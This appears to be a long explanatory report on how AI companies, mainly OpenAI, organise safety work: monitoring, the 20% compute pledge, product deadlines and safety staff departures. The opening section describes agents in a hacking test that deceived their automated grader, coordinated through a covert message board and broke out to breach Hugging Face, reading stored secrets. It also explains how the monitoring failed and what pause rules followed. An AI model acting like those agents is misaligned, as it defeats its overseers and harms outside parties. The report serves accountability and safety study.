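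| July 5–6 | Incident responders, after an outage and an alert | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19–20 | Responders, after another security alert | Agents active in OpenAI's own systems, then a link to Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests and informed Hugging Face |

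Some employees had seen the message board more than six weeks before the attack, and others had traced suspicious activity to it two weeks before. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people leading the response on July 5 did not know the board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". When WIRED asked why staff who knew had apparently not told senior colleagues, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

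OpenAI does not say which team saw the board in May or whom, if anyone, that team told. If it was a safety team, its finding failed to reach people who could act on it. If it was a group of engineers training models, they had a warning that safety and security leaders needed.

The response to the June 27 alert is harder to blame on a lack of information. The responders had connected the suspicious activity with the message board but still advised that the run could continue, possibly because some hacking is normal in a hacking test. An alignment researcher might have been more alarmed by agents cooperating when they were supposed to be separate, but OpenAI describes the people who made the decision only as on-call response staff.

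OpenAI is clearer about a gap in its monitoring. It already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning, but focused them on employees' use of coding agents and less on research work such as training and testing. OpenAI found that the agents were "highly explicit" in their written reasoning about their attempts to deceive the automatic grader.

Giving more employees permission to read the logs would not have solved this by itself. Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

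OpenAI says the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate when it already knew what to look for.

OpenAI also learned of the attack itself late. Hugging Face announced a security breach on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, said in a conference talk that staff had not realised the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The agents had also been able to read 956 secrets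 stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Even the date the breach began took time to establish. In the same talk, on August 5, Dalton and a colleague traced the breach to May 7, according to Forlini (2026). The technical report, published three weeks later, lists an earlier event on April 20, when agents wrote their first known file to the software service that later held the message board.

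OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour mainly to training that rewarded cheating, tasks that may have been impossible, and agents adopting one another's goals. It does not name the structure of its teams as a cause, but it writes that recognising such behaviour can require specialists from several teams, including alignment, security and post-training. It promises a more central response process, clearer ownership and clearer rules about who can stop a run. These remedies suggest that coordination was poor, but they would also make sense if staff had misjudged what they saw. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

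The METR investigation cannot settle why the warnings were missed, because its agreed scope excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. By TNW's account, the disputed break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team happened at the end of July, after the attack, so it cannot explain the missed warnings. Separation between teams is still a plausible reason why the May observation did not reach the response leaders, but so is a failure to recognize its importance.

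Under one of the new rules, OpenAI expects safety, security and research staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The responders on June 27 let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under this rule, they would have been expected to pause it unless they could establish that the alert was false. The rule only helps where monitors cover the activity, and in August OpenAI was still extending them to all work in which models use tools.

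## Computing power for safety research and the 20% pledge at OpenAI

Even a safety team with access to every document and checkpoint needs processors to run its tests. AI companies do this work on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once, which they link in clusters of thousands. A company can't use the same GPU to run a safety experiment while it is training the next model or serving customers, so someone has to decide how to divide the GPUs among these uses.

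### How a company divides its compute

AI companies divide their computing power among training models, running finished models (called "inference" and done mostly for customers), and research. The safety team's experiments usually draw on the research share, as do other teams' trial runs.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's spending, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on training and research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate relies on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so part of it is a forecast. Even on Epoch's highest assumptions for GPT-4.5 (100,000 chips running for 165 days at $3 an hour each), the model's final training run cost only about $1.2 billion of the $5 billion. Much of the rest probably paid for experiments and unreleased models, so a safety team is competing for computing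 power largely with other researchers.

At OpenAI, executives decide how to divide computing power among competing projects. Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company reassesses its compute budget every quarter. Between these reviews, researchers can ask for extra GPU time, known as "flex" compute. According to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen helps decide which ideas get compute and has had to rank about 300 research projects.

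OpenAI does not have enough computing power for everything it wants to do. Epoch AI estimates that the company was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Yet Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company would not have enough even for its two highest product priorities. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, believes it could have grown faster with more compute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*.

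An executive can estimate the revenue or weeks of training that the company gives up to run a safety experiment, but the benefit is much harder to estimate. The experiment may find no fault, or a fault that matters only in a model two years away. Someone who ranks 300 projects by what they add to the next model will put many safety projects near the bottom, even if they have nothing against safety.

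Getting only part of the computing power they request also hurts small teams more. A team with 50 experiments can drop the ten weakest, but a team that needs 1,000 GPUs for one experiment may learn nothing from 200. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, cites people close to OpenAI who said, for example, that its researchers outside language models often had their requests denied or got too little to test their ideas properly.

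Those researchers were not safety staff. The teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators also complained of neglect. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president who had led the company's work on reasoning, left after its leaders refused his requests for compute and staff, according to people close to him. Others familiar with the dispute said the chief scientist thought Tworek's approach less promising. Chen rejected the newspaper's overall picture and said that long-term, foundational research still got most of OpenAI's compute. Either way, a company's refusal of a safety team's request is weak evidence that it undervalues safety in particular, because it refuses many other requests too.

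### Which experiments need large models

In December 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team published experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In such an experiment, a small model labels thousands of examples, and researchers train a copy of a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compare this copy with another trained on correct answers. If the first does nearly as well, the large model has mostly avoided repeating the small model's mistakes.

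Each variation requires training the large model again. Using two small models would take far less computing power, but it would not test whether the method still works when one model is much more capable than the other.

Other safety work needs a lot of compute because it runs continuously. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a new system for monitoring the company's own models during training, testing and some internal use. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more compute-intensive AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. Although the investigators handle only the suspicious cases, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the models it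 covers, or about 20 extra GPUs for every 100 running a monitored model.

Some safety research needs hardly any compute. Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI has funded an independent alignment programme whose projects span game theory, cryptography and computational complexity (the study of how difficult problems are to solve). A theorist in one of these fields might try to prove when a limited checker can catch a much more capable party in a false claim, which requires time, good colleagues and perhaps a laptop.

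When OpenAI announced the grant, it wrote that companies like itself are in a unique position to do alignment research that requires the most advanced models and significant compute, because independent researchers often can't. The claim is plausible, though OpenAI has an interest in presenting itself as indispensable. If it is true, a compute shortage inside the company is especially damaging, because outsiders can't easily run the missing experiments, although a university could still hire theorists.

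### The pledge of July 2023

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Leike wrote at the time that most of the existing alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set the team the goal of solving, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Existing methods rely on humans to judge a model's answers, and OpenAI argued that humans could not reliably judge the work of such a system. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to do far more research than its own members could. It also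 planned to train deliberately misaligned models to check whether its tests would catch them. This work required an unusual amount of compute for a small team.

OpenAI stated the 20% pledge twice, in different words, in its announcement of the new team. The opening summary introduces the team and says the company is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, OpenAI repeats the figure of 20% of the compute secured to date, adds the words "over the next four years", and gives the purpose as solving "superintelligence alignment". It then calls the team its "chief basic research bet" but expects "many teams to contribute".

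Almost every part of the pledge is open to interpretation. The first version seems to give the compute to the team, while the second gives it to a problem that several teams might work on. The four years could be the period in which OpenAI spends the compute or the period in which it acquires it. The South China Morning Post took the second view, reporting the pledge as a fifth of the compute secured over the next four years, while The Decoder reported it as a fifth of "today's secured computing power". The Decoder's reading fits the words "to date" much better, but it still doesn't settle how much the team should have received in any given year.

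The pledge was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Leike called it "a pretty effective retention tool", in a passage from the investigation that thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #16*. Researchers who might have left for a competitor or a university had a reason to stay at OpenAI, where they expected to have the compute.

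### Refused requests

Less than a year later, Kahn reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. He cited about six people familiar with the team's work, who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. They said the team got far less than 20% in the quarterly budget and that executives routinely rejected its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

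Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and the rest of the board's majority voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman. Altman returned within days after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never came back to work, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. According to the sources, he had been the only team member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for the team's compute.

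One source disagreed about the timing, saying the problems had been there from the start. Both accounts can be true, since a shortage can exist for months and then get worse. But if this source is right, even a co-founder on the team could not secure the compute OpenAI had just promised in public. A team that depends on one influential leader is vulnerable anyway, because he may lose that influence for reasons unrelated to the team's research.

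When Leike left in May 2024, he said the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports part of this account. He gave no percentage, and his criticism of OpenAI's priorities went well beyond compute. How much the shortage harmed research is harder to judge. One source told Kahn that it had held up the team's more ambitious ideas, but did not say which experiments the team had to give up or what they might have found. The team had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it, also in May 2024.

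A team of 25 people may have struggled to use so much compute. If the pledge was worth a billion dollars, it came to about $40 million per member. That is a reasonable argument against handing it all over in the first quarter, before the team had experiments ready. It is less convincing as an explanation of the refusals, because the team was asking for much smaller amounts for particular work.

### OpenAI's reply to the senators

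On July 22, 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI. Their first question was whether the company would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what percentage such research was getting.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered nine days later that the company was still upholding the commitment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) summarises it as 20% of computing resources for safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon still tied the pledge to the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and wrote that it had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than those of one team. The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI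 was abandoning the pledge, so OpenAI did not have to give one.

Altman made an even broader version of the pledge on social media, which NDTV reprinted, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company. He didn't mention that the pledge covered only compute already secured, so a reader could easily take it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had in 2024 or would have later.

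OpenAI has a fair point about the team, because the 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute, and the compute was for a research problem as well as for the team. Replacing "superintelligence alignment" with "safety" is much harder to defend. The announcement described the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing efforts on current products such as ChatGPT and listed bias, disinformation and misuse among the other risks the company was already working on. "Superintelligence alignment" therefore meant a narrower and newer research problem. Under the 2024 wording, compute used for a ChatGPT filter could count towards the 20%.

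Altman and Brockman had already signalled in their May reply to Leike that they wanted to concentrate more on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. There are good arguments for this change, and it may even have increased OpenAI's total spending on safety, but it would still be a different use of the compute from the one the company had announced.

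### The figure of 1 to 2%

Neither Kahn's sources nor OpenAI had given a number for the compute the team received. Farrow and Marantz reported in 2026 that it had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who worked on the team or closely with it. Tech Brew repeats the figure from their article.

The New Yorker also reported that when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

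The New Yorker's figure can't be compared directly with the 20% pledge. OpenAI pledged a fixed amount, a fifth of the compute it had in July 2023, while the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute, which was growing. If the total had doubled by early 2024, a team with 2% of it would have had 4% of the July 2023 amount, which is still far below 20%.

### The pledge in numbers

A hypothetical calculation illustrates how much depended on the pledge's wording. Suppose OpenAI's total compute triples every year from July 2023. A "stock-year" is the work that the July 2023 processors could do in one year. OpenAI would then have 1 stock-year of compute in the first year, 3 in the second, 9 in the third and 27 in the fourth.

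The tripling is close to OpenAI's own figures. The company measures its capacity by the electricity its processors use, and The Decoder gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and a projected 1.9 for 2025. Computing power probably grew faster than electricity use, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

The percentages below are shares of all the compute OpenAI would have in that year.

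| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total in stock-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the July 2023 stock in every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8 |
| The same total, all spent in the fourth year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0.8 |
| A fifth of the July 2023 stock spread over four years, or 5% a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8 |

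Under the most generous reading of the pledge, safety researchers get 40 times as much compute as under the least generous one. On the first reading, the team's share falls from a fifth of the company's compute to less than a hundredth, even though the team keeps all its processors. By the fourth year, the rest of the company trains the newest models with 27 times the compute it had at the start, and the team's original stock may be too small to experiment on them.

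This dilution would have been a problem for the team even if OpenAI had delivered the full amount from the first day. The team had to keep control methods ahead of increasingly capable models, and those models would have grown while its compute stayed the same. Pledging a share of each year's total would have avoided the problem but required ten times as much compute over the four years, which may be why OpenAI tied its pledge to the compute it already had.

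The second reading also explains why a breach is so hard to prove. If OpenAI had promised a fifth of its July 2023 compute every year, 1% or 2% was far too little, and it would fall short even of the 5% schedule. But if OpenAI could leave everything until the fourth year, it didn't have to provide any compute before July 2026, and the team lasted only about ten months. OpenAI could refuse every request in 2023 and 2024, dissolve the team and still keep its promise by giving other safety researchers about 3% of its compute between July 2026 and July 2027.

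The team did not know which reading applied. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The source could imagine a schedule with 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure would fit this schedule almost exactly, but nobody has reported that OpenAI adopted it.

The New Yorker reports that Murati told Leike the promise had never been realistic. If the account is accurate, it is evidence that OpenAI did not plan to deliver the compute later, because an executive who expected to provide most of it in the fourth year could have told him to wait. OpenAI therefore probably gave the team much less compute than the team's leaders had expected, but it is much less certain that the company broke the literal terms of its announcement.

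### Old chips, queues and short budgets

Two teams with the same number of GPUs can have very different amounts of useful compute. A researcher on the Superalignment team told the New Yorker that most of its compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes that this was the reason, and there could have been another. For example, a company that needs to link its newest chips together for one enormous training run might give smaller projects the older ones.

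A chip's age matters because newer chips do more calculations per second. To compare chips, Epoch AI converts each company's hardware into an equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia chip (*AI Chip Users Documentation*). If a company with 100 GPUs gives its safety team two old ones, each a third as fast as the rest, the team has 2% of the chips but only about 0.7% of the computing power. Older chips often have less memory too, so a large model may need to run across many of them, which slows it down further. If the 1% to 2% in the New Yorker's account is a share of chips, it probably overstates what the team could do.

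When several groups share a cluster, a scheduling program usually decides which job runs first. A safety team whose jobs have the lowest priority may be allocated a reasonable share of the computing power and still wait days for a result it needs before a launch.

In at least one case in 2026, OpenAI gave safety work priority over other research. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused many research jobs in which models run code or use tools, then began moving them one by one into more secure computing environments. It said it was moving safety and alignment jobs first. The order mattered because a significant number of jobs for the new Astra model were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI did not say how many of the jobs already moved were safety jobs.

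A team also needs to know how long it will keep its compute. OpenAI reassesses its budget every quarter, so a researcher who plans a six-month experiment risks losing her GPUs halfway through. She may choose smaller experiments that she can finish in time, in which case the shortage affects her research even though nobody has refused her a request. Guaranteeing compute until an experiment ends, or giving a few months' notice before taking it away, would help. Either policy would leave the company somewhat less free to reassign compute, which executives want to be able to do when a competitor releases a better model.

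### Minimum budgets for safety

One way to protect small teams is to set a minimum share of resources in advance, so they don't have to argue for it every quarter. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their budgets into assessing and mitigating risks, according to the press release in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*. The paper has about two dozen authors, including several of the best-known researchers in AI, and appeared in *Science* in May 2024, the day before Kahn's report.

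An earlier version of the proposal was more specific about the total but less specific about the purpose, calling for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, The Decoder reported. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, which covered computing power, both versions cover money. A company could therefore comply mostly by hiring people, who would still have to compete for GPUs.

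Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports. A third of the research and development compute alone would be nearly $1.4 billion.

We can't tell from these figures how far Anthropic is from that level, because they don't separate safety from other research. Epoch's comparison includes two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026, but its table has no line for safety for them either. The comparison doesn't include Google DeepMind. OpenAI's August 2026 post gives a figure for monitoring but not for its total safety compute, and Chen said that most compute goes to long-term research, which includes far more than safety.

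The usual objection to minimum shares is that a company can meet them by relabeling existing work. For example, a company might use 2% of its compute for alignment research, 5% for monitoring its own models, 4% for filtering customers' requests, and 10% for training that teaches a model both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. It could report a safety share of 2% if it counted only alignment research, or 21% if it counted all four, without changing how it uses its compute.

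Some of this labelling would be honest. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI described reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, as a current alignment technique. The same training also makes ChatGPT pleasant and useful to customers, so there is no obviously correct way to divide its cost between safety and product development. A company under pressure to reach a third would naturally count all of it as safety spending.

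The computing power used for monitoring raises the same problem. Monitoring is valuable, and the computing power it needs rises with the amount of inference OpenAI monitors, so growth does not dilute it as it would a fixed amount. But if monitoring counts towards a minimum, a company could expand it while cutting research that might make the models themselves safer. Separate minimums for monitoring and research would prevent this, though the company would still have to decide where to count work that does both.

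A minimum can also leave processors unused if a safety team has too few good experiments ready. Executives could let other researchers borrow the unused processors, as long as the safety team can get them back when it needs them. Without that condition, the loan may become permanent, especially if a product comes to depend on the processors.

Despite these difficulties, OpenAI could have made a clearer promise in 2023. It could have promised the Superalignment team a twentieth of the computing power it had secured by that July for the first year, on chips of average speed, and let Sutskever and Leike choose the experiments. That is the smallest steady schedule in the table, and the team and the company could have checked by July 2024 whether OpenAI had kept to it.

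## Product deadlines, incentives and the standing of safety staff

A safety team can have every document, checkpoint and processor it asked for and still have little effect on what the company releases. Suppose a researcher finds, two weeks before a launch, that a model is too willing to help with a dangerous request. She is free to say so, but the product manager has promised his boss the launch date, his next promotion depends on meeting it, and the safety team always seems to want more time. He thanks her, leaves the fix for the next version and launches on time, and on his next project he brings in the safety team a little later.

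In this example, she lacks influence because of what the company rewards and what her colleagues have come to expect from her team. Nobody has broken a rule or hidden anything from her.

### Why good warnings earn little credit

A launch has a date, a user count and often a revenue figure, none of which exist for a harm that never happened. The table shows what colleagues see after a safety researcher asks for a delay.

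| | She was right | She was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company delays the launch | A delay and no harm | A delay and no harm |
| The company launches on time | Harm | A successful launch |

If the company heeds a safety researcher's warning, her colleagues can't tell whether it was correct. They find out that she was right only if the company overrules her and something goes wrong. Many warnings also concern a small chance of a large harm. A researcher who correctly puts the risk of a serious accident at 5% will look wrong 19 times out of 20.

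Each uneventful launch makes the next warning easier to dismiss. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws a parallel between technology companies and NASA before the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Diane Vaughan's study of the disaster found that NASA's engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures responsibly and still came to carry on as if nothing was wrong. NASA had at least defined the losses it would not tolerate, such as a death, which the technology companies had not done.

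The same bias affects people's careers through performance reviews. One person told Metcalf and colleagues that technology workers are rewarded for revenue, launches and the time users spend on a site. At nearly every meeting of ethics staff that the researchers attended, people discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual reviews. Companies also rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, so a manager who cancels a dangerous one gets little public credit.

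### Interviews with ethics staff

Metcalf and colleagues did fieldwork and interviewed 17 people at large companies with offices in California. Most had formal responsibility for ethics. They often couldn't say where in the hierarchy their work belonged, because legal, policy, research and product design all had some claim to it. A senior research leader said colleagues would ignore an ethics process that felt like a roadblock, "because they don't have to".

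*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations about their work on responsible AI. Eleven did this work voluntarily on top of their official jobs, and one interviewee said many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. In several cases, the organisation created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was already on its way to users.

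Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as disastrous press coverage. Some staff used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out about a problem. When Rakova and colleagues presented early results at a workshop, several groups of participants wanted people at many levels to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support for a veto doesn't show what product managers would accept.

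*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at technology and consulting firms with at least 6,000 employees. Their colleagues were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help. One former employee of a large technology company, called Sam in the study, recalled that nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams would tell her they had no time because they had to launch.

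Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model. By then, they had to rush to make any major change before the deadline, if they could make it at all. Another interviewee, Gabriel, thought that most of the resulting anger would disappear if reviews came early, and wondered why they so rarely did. One possible reason is that a manager who expects an objection has an incentive to put off hearing it. The delay makes the objection more disruptive, so the manager remembers the reviewers as a threat to the launch and puts off the next review too.

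Ethics staff who could not order changes had to rely on persuasion and personal relationships. Frequent reorganisations kept breaking up those relationships, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Some staff adapted their language. Kate, who had worked at several companies, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help engineers make a better product. This can work well when the safer product is also the better one, but she has little to say when the right advice is to cancel the product. Several interviewees described cases in which the best solution was not to use AI at all.

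Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether their company had a responsible-AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. Six acquaintances are far too few for an estimate, but their answers are consistent with an interview with a director at one company. He had never consulted its fairness team and said ethical issues rarely came up there, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms.

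All three studies rely mainly on what ethics staff say about their own position. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The people who agreed to talk may have been unusually frustrated, or the worst cases may be among those who declined. None of the studies measured whether products did less harm where ethics staff had more influence.

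### From ethics staff to frontier safety teams

Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, differ from these firms. OpenAI and Anthropic employ full-time safety researchers, publish rules for testing models before release and often discuss AI risk. The findings about volunteers and little-known teams therefore apply poorly to them.

Some frontier safety teams can also give engineers a clearer standard to meet. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that engineers wanted a specific fairness target, such as 80% or 85%, but that they often had none to give. A team that tests for dangerous capabilities can agree on a threshold with executives before testing. If a model crosses it, the company has already promised a response, so the tester doesn't have to argue for one in launch week.

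Alignment researchers who study future models rarely have such a threshold. Their work can still earn them standing when it improves a current product. Goldman (2024) notes in *Exodus at OpenAI* that researchers worried about future systems developed some of the best ways to control today's models. But a researcher whose method will matter only for a model three years away has, much like the ethics staff, nothing to show at the next performance review.

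The findings about deadlines apply best to frontier companies. The team that tested GPT-4o had a formal role but still had to work around a date that executives had chosen. Reorganisations are also common at frontier companies. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, lasted ten months. But the evidence for both similarities comes from press reports about OpenAI alone. Metcalf and Rakova did their interviews before ChatGPT existed, and none of the three samples was chosen to represent frontier safety teams.

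### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft had a set of AI principles and an Office of Responsible AI that turned them into company rules. A separate ethics and society team helped designers and engineers apply the principles to products. One former employee said people would read the principles and not know how they applied. The team also designed a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might cause harm.

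One of Microsoft's responsible AI teams had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023). A reorganisation in October 2022 (date from 80 Level) left it with about seven. Microsoft moved most of the others elsewhere in the company.

Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, explained the change. He said Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing staff hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed", and that much of the team would move as a result. An employee asked him to reconsider, citing the company's negative effects on society. He declined, but told the group that the team was "evolving" and that more of its work would happen inside the product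 teams. On March 6, 2023, Microsoft told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team.

The recording is unusually strong evidence because an executive himself told the affected staff that speed was the reason. It is weaker evidence about the final decision in March, which was part of company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people. Cost may have played a larger part by then.

Microsoft said that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. That number could have grown over six years and still have fallen since 2020. It could also include engineers who spent nearly all their time shipping a search engine, whereas the ethics and society team worked on the principles full-time. Microsoft gave no figures that would settle either point.

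One of the team's last projects concerned Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions. The team found that a prompt with little more than an artist's name and a medium produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In a memo, it warned that this could damage Microsoft's brand, and proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for artists' work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few test countries. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts can be true if the company made other changes, but in that case it still didn't adopt the team's main proposals, even though the team had presented the problem as a business risk.

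### Jan Leike's resignation

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the same week the company launched GPT-4o. Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with him, had announced his own departure that Tuesday. Leike published his reasons on Friday, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and had finally reached a breaking point, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

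His main complaint was that OpenAI should have been putting much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and effects on society as well as his own field. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes lacked compute. *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (Axios, 2024) quotes him as writing that, over the past years, safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his appeal to his former colleagues to change the company's culture from within.

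Sam Altman agreed with Leike that there was a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. In a longer reply on Saturday, Altman and Greg Brockman pointed to their record of raising awareness of AI's risks, the work that had gone into releasing GPT-4 safely, and the Preparedness Framework they had adopted the year before. They wrote that they didn't yet know when they would reach their safety bar for future releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

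The two sides disagree mainly about whether safety work competes with product work. Leike wrote as if it does, since staff time and computing power used for one are not available to the other. Altman and Brockman wrote of a "harmony of safety and capabilities", in a passage that Quartz quotes. They have a point, because a model that ignores its instructions is both unsafe and a poor product. But this harmony doesn't help a company decide how to divide a fixed budget. *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, the full reply that Brockman posted for both men, does not mention the team's compute or how much of the company's effort went to safety, so it neither answers nor concedes Leike's specific complaints.

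### "Us versus them"

That Friday, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the Superalignment team and was spreading its members across its research groups. Critics took this as further evidence that the company had lost interest in safety. But several safety experts disagreed, telling The Information anonymously that separating the team from OpenAI's other researchers may have been a problem all along, partly because it could create an us-versus-them dynamic.

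OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own name and mission, and everyone at the company could read the 20% compute pledge. Another researcher who lost a bid for GPUs could blame the safety team. Its members spent their days on how advanced AI could go wrong, while the colleagues around them were trying to build it faster. Each group would hear about the other mostly when they disagreed. A separate team can also encourage everyone else to treat safety as somebody else's job, and Ali and colleagues found product teams that reacted to ethics staff this way.

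The argument has a weakness, because OpenAI had a more obvious source of division. Fortune (2024) reported that staff loyalties split between Altman and Sutskever after the board fired Altman in November 2023 with Sutskever's support. Most employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned, but Fast Company Middle East notes that Leike's name was not on it. After this, colleagues might have distrusted a team led by Sutskever and Leike wherever its members sat. Kahn's source who said the compute problems went back to the beginning is better evidence for the structural explanation, since those problems would predate the boardroom fight.

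Disbanding a team can end the rivalry by leaving one side without a leader. The Information also reported that the new arrangement seemed to give Altman more direct power. A researcher who joins a larger group may get on better with her colleagues but find that nobody senior will argue for her work.

### Do departures cause more departures?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. By late August about 16 remained. He said that people had left without coordinating, "individually giving up", and that those focused on AGI safety were becoming increasingly marginal.

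His account suggests that departures of safety staff lead to more departures. When a senior safety researcher leaves, the team loses the person who could get a meeting with the chief executive or win an argument over compute. The remaining researchers get less done and have less say, so some of them leave too. With fewer of them at the company, their concerns begin to sound eccentric. Kokotajlo said that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. New researchers with the same worries may then prefer to work elsewhere.

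The fall from 30 to 16 does not prove that this happened, because a group that lost a constant 7.6% of its members every month, with no new hires, would shrink by the same amount in eight months. If the loop was operating, people should have left faster after an influential colleague did. The published names fit this. In mid-May, Fortune (2024) listed two safety researchers who had left that year before Sutskever and Leike, and a third whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking. Goldman names eight more who left after them, in little more than three months. But reporters were paying closer attention by then and may have missed earlier exits, and Kokotajlo called the exodus "slow and steady".

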